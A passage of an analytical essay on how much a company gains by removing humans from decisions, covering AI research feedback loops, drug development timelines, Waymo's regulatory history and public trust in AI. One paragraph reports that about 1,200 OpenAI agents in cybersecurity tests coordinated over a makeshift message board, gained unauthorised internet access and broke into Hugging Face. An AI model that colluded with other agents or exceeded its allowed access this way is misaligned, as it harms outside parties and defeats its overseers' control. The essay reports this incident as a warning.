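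If r is 1 or less, fully automated research does not accelerate. Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself with people still doing part of the work. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their rough calculation, each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's engineers reported in the spring that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so this comes to 9% a point, compounded. To meet the 15% threshold, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

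Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is too high, which would put the loop even further below the threshold. They also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, and their figures predate the models released this autumn. So the loop is probably getting stronger, but the evidence does not show that it has become self-sustaining.

Tadepalli also finds that an explosion does not require full automation, but AI has to improve fast enough in two ways. It must become able to do more of the tasks, or the remaining human work will limit progress. It must also run more efficiently, or the company will spread the same AI labour over more and more tasks. Tadepalli gives each kind of progress its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. The estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency.

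When Tadepalli varied the uncertain inputs in 200,000 simulations, an explosion occurred in 49% of them. That figure isn't an estimate of how likely an explosion is, because the model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which may be the main obstacle. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Knowing how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

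### What is the last human step worth?

Suppose AI can do every part of the research equally well, but a rival reserves some of it for people. Tadepalli's formula for combining research tasks gives an idea of the cost:

R = [a^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is total research effort, a is the share of tasks that AI does, X is AI labour and L is human labour. σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The table shows the factor by which a defector's research effort grows when it gives all the tasks to AI.

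| Share of tasks the rival reserves for people | With 1,000 AI researchers per person | With 100,000 AI researchers per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 170 times | 17,000 times |
| 10% | 4.8 times | 280 times |
| 1% | 1.04 times | 2.5 times |

A leading AI company could realistically have 1,000 AI researchers for every human one. Chan and colleagues estimate that such a company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI takes about as much computing power to run as today's models. These companies employ thousands of human researchers.

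At that ratio, a rival that reserves 1% of the tasks for humans loses very little, because all its people can concentrate on them. Reserving 10% would be a serious handicap. As the AI workforce grows, even 1% becomes a serious handicap, so the rival would have to keep handing more tasks to AI to stay close.

The formula counts only the amount of work, not time spent waiting for a decision. Suppose the rival follows Chan and colleagues' schedule but pauses for two days during each doubling so that humans can make decisions. The pause adds 1.5% to the first doubling, which takes 137 days, but 13% to the ninth, which takes 15 days. When the defector completes its ninth doubling, the rival is only just completing its eighth, so the rival's software is half as good. If every doubling took 137 days, the same pauses would put the rival about a week behind after 17 months.

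Removing the last human step therefore gains a defector little while progress is steady, and a great deal once progress accelerates. A rival that keeps the step could avoid most of the delay by letting other work continue while people decide. But this gets harder as the loop speeds up, because people would be deciding about models that the rival is about to replace.

Removing people also creates risks that these calculations leave out. A model with a hidden fault could pass it on to the models it trains, and fewer people would understand the work well enough to notice. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take cybersecurity tests separately began coordinating over a makeshift message board. They got unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks,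 so weak oversight delayed it longer than many human decisions would have.

### The cost of waiting six weeks

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, dates the delay from November to January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

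The effect is so small because the rest of the research continues. Staff can keep testing ideas, and the company can use the chips for something else. This happened at OpenAI in August, when new security rules restricted work on its Astra model. The number of chips running training experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, so the total hardly changed.

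Waiting after every new model delays progress more than waiting once. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that a company that did this throughout the acceleration would reach full automation of AI research about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. These delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

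The estimate of two to three days suggests a company can postpone one large training run without falling far behind. For the same reason, the postponement gives society very little extra time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, similarly considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short.

But the estimate is a poor guide to how much keeping people in the loop would slow research, because Anthropic's delay does not add a human decision to each round. The 14-day wait is a better comparison. If people spent two weeks examining each new model before it could join the research, this would probably delay the later milestones by a similar amount, around two to five weeks. This assumes the AI Futures Project's model is roughly right, and its results vary widely around the median.

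A delay of a few weeks could still matter if rivals did not also wait, because each week would bring much more progress than it does now. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warn that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone at once. This would prevent a company from gaining a lead by continuing while others slowed down, without requiring any one company to give up its own lead.

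## Where do physical processes and missing data set the pace?

AI research can fit many rounds of experiments into a year because they run on chips. Most other research, and nearly all construction, has to wait for something outside the computer. A plant breeder who wants to know whether a new wheat survives the winter has to sow it in autumn and check it in spring. If the breeder then takes a week to choose the next seeds, a defector that chooses in a second gains at most one week a year, or about 2%. It may gain nothing, because neither can sow again until autumn.

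The same thing happens wherever the next decision needs a fact that can only come from waiting, a physical process or an observation. The outside waiting time in the speed-up formula is then so long that removing the human time hardly changes the total.

### One drug from target to approval

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to pick the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. According to the company's own account, *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug*, its AI identified the protein in 2019 and the company chose its drug candidate 18 months later, in February 2021. The company now gives its average for this stage as 13 months, against 2.5 to 4 years for the industry.

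Testing the drug in people has taken much longer. In an early trial, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in Phase III, the last and largest stage of trials. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and the main results are due in October 2029. If that date holds, the company will have spent a year and a half finding the drug and more than eight and a half years testing it.

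This is a normal pace. The table combines Insilico's figure for the industry's first stage with durations for 2011 to 2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

| Stage | Typical time | What mostly takes the time | What better or faster decisions can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | 2.5 to 4 years | Making and testing molecules | More than half of it |
| Phase I: safety and dose | 2.3 years | Watching for side effects as doses rise | Planning and analysis |
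| Phase II: does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | Finding, treating and following patients | Recruitment, and the choice of drug and patients |
| Phase III: does it work in large groups? | 3.3 years | The same, with many more patients | Recruitment |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | Officials checking the evidence | Preparing the application |

Cutting the first stage to 13 months saves 17 to 35 months, or 11 to 20% of the total. The true share is a little smaller because these figures leave out animal safety tests. The saving is still useful, but Insilico achieved it by using AI to augment chemists and biologists, who stayed in charge of the work. A rival with the same AI could therefore save the same time without removing anyone.

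No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA is due to decide in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). In its two main trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against about 12% on a placebo. It also beat an approved competitor in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). Researchers identified the molecule in 2020, so reaching an FDA decision will have taken about seven years. The company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research avoids calling it an AI drug.

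### The months between trials

A defector could save the most time in the periods when no trial is running. After each trial, staff analyse the results, decide whether to continue, raise money and plan the next one. *Global Trends in R&D 2025*, by IQVIA, a company that runs and studies clinical trials, reports that these periods total 17 months of the 9.3 years from the start of Phase I to approval. A defector that eliminated these gaps entirely would finish in 7.9 years, or 1.18 times as fast.

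That is an upper limit, since part of each gap is spent making the drug and getting permission for the next trial. Rivals can also shorten the gaps while keeping people in charge. The gaps had grown to 32 months by 2022, largely because of the pandemic, and the industry then cut them by 15 months in two years.

Better AI has not yet made clinical development faster overall. It took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024 by IQVIA's revised figures (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The gaps between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), and slow recruitment also contributed. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), one investor says AI would probably speed up statistics and paperwork, but not opening hundreds of trial sites and signing up patients.

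Choosing the right drug matters more than any of these delays. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass Phase I, 33% pass Phase II and 25 to 30% pass Phase III, so only about 6% get through all three. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I 75% of the time, well above similar programmes without AI, but did no better in Phase II. The sample is small, but the results fit the idea that AI has become good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules and is still poor at predicting whether they will help patients.

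Improving the Phase II pass rate is worth far more than improving the Phase I rate. Raising the Phase I rate from 70% to 75% would add less than half a successful drug per hundred entering trials, while doubling the Phase II rate would add about six. A company that made all its decisions instantly would still have to guess which drugs will pass Phase II, and its guesses would be no better than those of a rival with the same AI and data.

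### Factories and reactors

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced a large factory in Arizona in May 2020, began building it in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. Builders had to pour concrete, build nearly dust-free rooms and install machines that only a few firms can make. AI can improve the design and the order of work, but construction still has to wait for crews and machines to arrive.

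Engineers tune the chip manufacturing process until enough of the chips work. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to manufacture, so when a change shows its effect only in finished chips, engineers wait that long to see the result. A day spent on human approval adds about 1% to that wait.

Power plants can take even longer to build. At the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, workers poured the first concrete for a new reactor in 2013, and it entered service in 2023, several years late. Builders had started before the design was complete and later had to redo faulty work. Better decisions might therefore have saved years, but making the same decisions faster would have saved very little and might have led to more rework.

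### Observations nobody has made

A fast actor can also get stuck because the data it needs do not exist. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, recounts an argument by Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro. Koller expects AI to transform medicine eventually, but rejects the assumption that scientists already know enough human biology for AI to find cures in it. Biologists have measured hundreds of millions of single cells, for example, but these cover only a few kinds of cell and a few ways of disturbing them. Koller thinks AI that works from such limited knowledge may mostly produce failures faster.

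Some facts are missing because the event is rare. If a side effect occurs in a share p of patients, the chance that a trial of n patients contains no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so researchers need about 30,000 patients to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000. Phase III trials usually have 300 to 3,000. Even if all 320 patients in the rentosertib trial took the drug, a side effect that occurs in one patient in 200 would have a 20% chance of not appearing. An AI might suspect the danger from observations of similar molecules, but where there are none, extra computing cannot reveal how common the side effect is.

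People's future behaviour is also hard to predict from existing records. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had almost 13,000 variables on about 4,200 American families, covering each child's life from birth to age nine. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

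A simple formula with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to what happened, which suggests that the limit lay mainly in the data. Today's models might find a little more in the same records. But these results are better support than the test scores of Swedish executives for Barak and Edelman's claim that human affairs become unpredictable beyond some horizon.

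A defector could pull ahead where it can create the missing data itself. An online shop learns within hours how customers respond to a new price, so a system that picks each test without waiting for approval can run many more tests. But a government that wants to know how a school reform affects adult earnings has to wait until the children grow up.

### Ways around the wait

Optimists reply that intelligence does not have to accept these delays, and there are several cases where people have found a way around them.

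Simulation can replace an experiment. The AI system AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and King notes that its database covers more than 200 million proteins. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Shaywitz attributes AlphaFold's success to decades of experiments that had supplied correct answers to learn from, and to proteins folding in much the same way across species. But whether a molecule cures a disease depends on much more than its fit with one protein. Scientists know of more than a million molecules that bind to some biological target, yet only thousands of drugs are on the market.

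Running steps in parallel can save even more time. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* examines ten years of European registrations and finds a median clinical development time of 7.3 years. The fastest COVID-19 vaccines took eight months, about one-eleventh of that. Companies overlapped trial stages that normally follow one another, and governments paid for production before the results were in. The virus was also so common that the trials quickly had enough cases to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers. This is the best evidence that a seemingly physical limit on speed can be overcome, and it happened with people making the decisions throughout.

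Trials of more effective drugs can also be smaller. The number of patients needed to show that a drug works falls with the square of its effect, so doubling the effect cuts the number to a quarter. With a difference as large as zasocitinib's, fifteen patients in each group would very probably have been enough. But companies still need hundreds or thousands of patients to look for side effects.

Doctors can sometimes measure an early indicator that predicts a later outcome, as lower cholesterol predicts fewer heart attacks. The FDA can grant accelerated approval based on such indicators, and drugs that receive it finish clinical development about three years sooner. Shaywitz, who worked on early indicators at the drug company Merck, warns that someone first has to show that the indicator predicts the outcome. That means measuring both in many patients, which takes years. A proven indicator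 also helps competitors, so few companies want to pay for the work.

None of these methods requires removing people from decisions. They depend on good ideas, money and sometimes a regulator's agreement, and a rival with equally good AI can use all of them.

### What people still do in automated laboratories

Robots can shorten the experiments themselves. King uses "self-driving laboratory" for a laboratory that chooses, carries out and analyses physical experiments within a set domain. People define the goal, the permitted actions and the limits, and the system then runs repeated rounds of experiments without further human input.

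In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed a robotic laboratory through six rounds of experiments on making proteins outside living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut production costs by 40% from the best earlier result. People still handled the chemicals and improved the laboratory's procedures. Because the model designed thousands of experiments at a time, a scientist who spent an hour reviewing each round would have added six hours to a project that lasted months.

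Other systems leave more of the physical work to people. Robin, a set of AI agents for biology described in a 2026 paper, searches the literature, forms hypotheses, proposes experiments and interprets the results. According to King, Robin's main limitation is that it has no fully automated way to carry out the experiments. Taking people out of Robin's decisions would save little time while people still had to do the laboratory work.

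The defector gains most when experiments are quick and each depends on the last. Suppose a robot needs 20 minutes per experiment and runs day and night. It completes 72 experiments a day. If a scientist who works eight hours a day takes ten minutes to approve each one, the laboratory completes only 16. The defector learns from 4.5 times as many experiments, which could be decisive in a race to find a better catalyst or battery material.

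A rival can recover nearly all of this by approving a safe range of temperatures and ingredients in the morning and letting the robot work within it. It would lose time only on experiments outside that range. That delay may be worthwhile because, as King points out, a mistaken laboratory command, unlike most mistaken sentences, can damage equipment or create a safety hazard.

### How much is more intelligence worth?

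Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, built a forecast on these limits in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists often ask how much a firm's output rises when it adds one worker and changes nothing else. Amodei proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much a task benefits from more intelligence and what holds it back once intelligence is plentiful.

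The obstacles in the essay include the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics. Amodei expects most of them to limit AI heavily at first and less as it finds ways around them, though it will not get around the laws of physics. He predicts that powerful AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace.

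This is a forecast by the head of a company that sells AI, and two years later the time from first trial to approval has not fallen. The forecast could still prove right, because its period starts only once AI is better than leading experts in most fields, and drugs designed by today's best models have not had time to get through trials. The vaccines also show that a tenfold speed-up was possible for one disease with enormous funding. If Amodei is right, though, most of the gain would come from better ideas and better-chosen experiments, and rivals that use AI to assist human decision-makers would share it.

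Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, sets out an economic model in which physical work holds back growth for much longer. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, often take far more computing than tasks they find hard, such as algebra. In Bara's worked example, output Y depends equally on mental work M and physical work P:

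Y = √(M × P)

If AI multiplies mental work by 100 while physical work stays the same, output rises only tenfold. Bara assumes that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of mental work, and that computing grows by about 22% a year. Under these assumptions, AI takes over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92 years.

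These dates are unreliable because the example uses an estimate of the world's AI computing power per second as the total for a year. With the correct yearly total and the other assumptions unchanged, AI could take over the physical work after about six years. The model is therefore little help in predicting when robots will catch up, but it shows how physical work limits the gains until they do.

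The limit is tighter if extra mental work cannot make up for missing physical work, because physical work is then a weak link that holds down total output. A formula that allows less substitution is Y = 2MP / (M + P), where Y is output, M is mental work and P is physical work. If M and P both start at 1 and P stays there, output can never more than double, however much mental work AI adds.

A defector's advantage depends heavily on which formula is right. Suppose the defector does 200 units of mental work and its rival does 100, and each does one unit of physical work. The defector produces 41% more than its rival by Bara's formula but only 0.5% more by the other. It could use its extra mental work to design better robots, which would raise P, but it would still have to build them, and its rival could be doing the same.

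If physical limits loosen, removing people becomes more valuable because human decisions take up a larger share of the remaining time. Two months of deliberation hardly matter when drug development takes more than six years. If better indicators and parallel trials cut the total to eight months, removing the same two months would shorten it by a quarter. But people can also decide faster when delay is harmful, and the vaccine makers fitted all their human decisions into eight months.

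## Where do law and trust keep humans in place?

Physical limits hold back all companies, but a company that removes humans from its decisions might escape legal and social limits. Wheat takes just as long to ripen if the grower breaks the law. But a rule that a doctor must sign every prescription slows only those who follow it, and a customer's wish to deal with a person matters only to sellers who need that customer. A company could escape such limits by moving to another country, hiding the fact that no human is deciding, or owning the whole process so that it needs no one else's consent.

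### Waymo's crash record and California's freeways

Driverless taxis are the best test because Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has removed the driver and publishes its results. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020.

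*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, reaches a similar result for 2021 to 2024. Waymo's driverless cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than people, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. In San Francisco, they had only 35% fewer of these reportable crashes.

Both comparisons are with ordinary drivers, some of them drunk, tired or in old cars. Neither shows how Waymo would compare with a rival that had the same software and a person at the wheel to supervise it. That person's wage would add to the cost of every trip, but their supervision might add little safety. IIHS notes that supervising a partly automated car is monotonous and leads to lapses of attention.

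On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were blocking traffic. Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions. But in May it had paused freeway rides in several cities to improve how its cars respond to construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars over a fault that could make them drive into closed construction zones, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

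The 82% figure could not have settled the matter, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways and an average crash rate does not show whether a car can recognise a closed road. To return to freeways, Waymo has to convince the DMV that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Performance did matter, but the regulator chose which kind of performance to consider. Meanwhile, Waymo can still use freeways with a person on board, and it plans to keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

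Human drivers also stray into construction zones, but the police can fine the driver responsible while everyone else keeps driving. Waymo's cars share their software, so a mistake by three of them suggests that the rest could make it too, and a single order took all of them off the freeways. A defector that runs many copies of one driver gets labour at scale, but losing one licence would stop every copy.

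Getting permission also takes time when nothing has gone wrong. The DMV approved a larger operating area for Waymo, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. Waymo then needed a second regulator to approve its updated passenger safety plan. It applied in January, and the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved the plan on 14 August, almost nine months after the DMV's decision. Waymo had told CBS News that it would carry its first San Diego riders in mid-2026.

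Even Waymo still uses people, because its cars can request help from remote staff when a situation is unclear. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested help with dark traffic lights at once that the requests piled up, and some cars blocked junctions while they waited. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials can also order a company to have its cars leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and that a company that fails to do so can lose its permit. These arrangements put people on the loop of a whole fleet, which takes far fewer people than having one driver per car.

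### What Europe's oversight duty requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess credit. Under *Article 14*, developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. The Article does not require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough.

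It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can waive this for the police and border control.

No company has to comply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the heavy burden on companies partly to delays in writing the technical standards they need. Once the duty applies, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

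The amended law also lets a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). A defector could use this exemption to sell a system that nobody can properly oversee. But it could not significantly improve the design while its rivals updated theirs, and few AI companies could compete that way for long.

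It is also unclear how much protection the duty will give. Mitchell and colleagues observe that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at each decision.

### Doctors, lawyers and lorry drivers

In medicine, the law usually requires a licensed person to diagnose and prescribe. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy by itself, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. California requires a doctor or other qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary.

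Regulators have made exceptions for AI that has been tested on a narrow task. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI handled that class alone. Any company can seek such an exception, so the first to get one gains a head start but does not shut out its rivals.

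Courts have moved less toward letting AI replace lawyers. In 2023 the American company DoNotPay planned to have an AI argue a traffic case by dictating to the defendant through an earpiece. It dropped the plan after its founder was warned that he could be prosecuted for practising law without a licence. The US Federal Trade Commission later made the company pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human one. Lawyers also remain responsible for AI work they do not check. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

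The AI Act treats AI that helps judges interpret the law as high-risk, and its preamble says that the final decision must remain with humans. Private arbitration, where both sides agree on who will settle their dispute, allows more freedom to experiment. The American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that need no hearing, but a human arbitrator reviews each decision before issuing it.

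Driving a heavy lorry also requires a special licence. At the end of 2025, California still prohibited driverless heavy lorries, partly because of opposition from organised labour, but its Department of Motor Vehicles was drafting rules to allow them (FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*). Texas already allowed them, and the company Aurora began driverless deliveries there in spring 2025. Within weeks PACCAR, which made the lorries, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, although it said the person was not needed for safety.

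### Moving, hiding and owning everything

How easily a defector can escape depends on the limit:

| Limit | Moving abroad | Hiding the automation | Owning the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits for driverless vehicles | Opens other roads, but not California's | Hard with an empty driver's seat | Works on private land |
| EU oversight duty | Fails if the output is meant for use in the EU | Possible until an inspection or complaint | Fails, because the duty also covers systems a firm builds for itself |
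| Licences for doctors and lawyers | Fails for local patients and courts | Possible if a professional signs without looking | Fails, because the patient or client is still an outsider |
| Customers' distrust | Helps only where customers are less wary | Often works until customers find out | Works if the firm needs no customers, as when it trades its own money |

The European Commission's *Recital 22* explains that the AI Act covers foreign companies whose systems produce output intended for use in the EU, "to prevent the circumvention" of its rules. A bank in Frankfurt therefore cannot avoid the duty of human oversight by sending its loan applications to an unsupervised AI in another country. A company can ignore the Act if it gives up its European sales.

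Hiding the automation behind a nominal reviewer is easier, because an outsider cannot see how carefully someone read a file. European data protection law already restricts letting a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect people. Uber argued that staff had reviewed its decisions to close the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, but in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic. The case reached court because the drivers sued, and job applicants who never learn why they were rejected are less likely to sue.

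A company that hides problems from a regulator can lose its whole business. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another vehicle had hit her. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. General Motors, which owned Cruise and had spent more than $10 billion on it, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

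A company that owns its whole operation can remove humans most easily when it works far from the public. The mining company Rio Tinto has used driverless lorries at its Australian iron ore mines since 2008, long before they could carry goods on a public highway. It owns the pit and the lorries, and keeps other traffic away from them. A defector could similarly automate its own warehouses, research or investments without asking customers to trust the AI. Law and trust constrain the company again when it has to sell something or when its activities put outsiders at risk.

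### When people choose the machine

Trust matters to a company because it affects whether people buy. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge (2019) offered business students a free stress assessment. 40% signed up when told a doctor would do it, but only 26% did when told a computer would. The researchers described both as equally accurate, so the students were not simply choosing the better diagnosis. In related experiments, people no longer resisted the AI if it advised a doctor who made the decision.

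A company that replaces salespeople with AI could gain a lot by hiding it. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial company, who received a sales call from either a chatbot or a person. The chatbot sold as much as the company's skilled staff and four times as much as its inexperienced staff, but its sales fell by almost 80% when it said at the start of the call that it was a machine. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to disclose that they are machines unless this is obvious, so a company that hid its AI from customers there would now be breaking the law.

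People knew much less about AI in 2019, and more recent evidence is more favourable to AI. In a 2025 experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, a human recruiter or an AI interviewed 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, and some applicants could choose between them. Of these, 78% picked the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer, though human recruiters made every hiring decision.

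Negotiating partners have accepted AI for small contracts. In a Walmart trial, a chatbot negotiated with 89 suppliers and reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. Many of these suppliers were too small to get much attention from Walmart's own buyers, so their alternative to an AI was often no negotiation at all. A government or large company might be much less willing to negotiate an important deal with an AI if no person takes responsibility for what it agrees to.

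Some companies have brought people back. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive said too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people so customers could always reach one. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts in August 2025 after a new voice bot did not reduce the workload as expected. But Klarna kept its assistant, which still handled most conversations. These companies had removed too many people for the AI they had in 2024 and 2025, but today's AI may not disappoint customers in the same way.

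Passengers' trust in driverless taxis seems to have grown along with the safety record. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) puts them at more than half a million by November 2026. Part of this growth came from adding cars and cities, so prices are better evidence of trust. In spring 2025 the price-comparison app Obi found that an average ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 with Waymo and $15.58 with Uber, so many passengers were paying about 30% more for a car without a driver.

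Most people who had never ridden in a self-driving car remained wary of them. In surveys by the American motoring organisation AAA, the share of US drivers who would trust a self-driving car rose only from 9% in 2024 to 13% in 2025. Waymo can still find passengers, but wary drivers vote and share the road with its cars.

### Temporary caution or lasting preference?

If people object to AI only because it is unproven, the limits should loosen as the evidence grows. This has happened with retinal scans and with Waymo, which has expanded from city to city. But more evidence can also reveal new problems, as it did on California's freeways, and the public may raise its standards. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls being safer than human drivers "better than nothing" but still "an unlivable standard".

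Other limits may last because people want a human to decide for reasons other than accuracy. A defendant may want a judge who can be held to account for the sentence, even if software would sentence more consistently. Part of this preference may depend on how the AI behaves. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) found that Americans considered human judges fairer than AI ones, but the gap narrowed if the AI held a hearing and gave reasons that people could follow. Workers whose jobs are at stake also have a reason to defend rules that require a human, even if AI's safety record improves.

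One way to judge how long a rule requiring a human will last is to ask whether people would still want it if they knew the AI made fewer mistakes than a person. Safety drivers and doctors who renew routine prescriptions are there mainly to prevent errors, so the requirements for them will probably weaken within years. Requirements for human judges will probably last much longer.

A defector gains less from either outcome than it might expect. When a regulator drops a requirement for everyone, the defector keeps only the lead it built by getting permission first. That lead can be large. Waymo has been the only company with a permit to run a driverless service in California, but it earned that position by satisfying regulators. Where patients still prefer doctors, a clinic that keeps its doctors can attract those who would refuse a computer's assessment, and may be able to charge them more.

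## Can an advantage in a few domains become a general one?

A defector might take a large lead in some kinds of cyber attack and, if progress accelerates, in AI research. But a firm or state with such a lead still needs electricity, factories, customers and allies. The most developed argument that the lead would stay narrow comes from growth economics.

### Unlimited software would make a country 2% richer

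A weak link is a task that other tasks cannot replace, so a shortage of it holds down total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what a country would gain if machines did some of its tasks for free and in unlimited amounts. Let s be the share of national output that those tasks account for, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Output then rises by a factor of:

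(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

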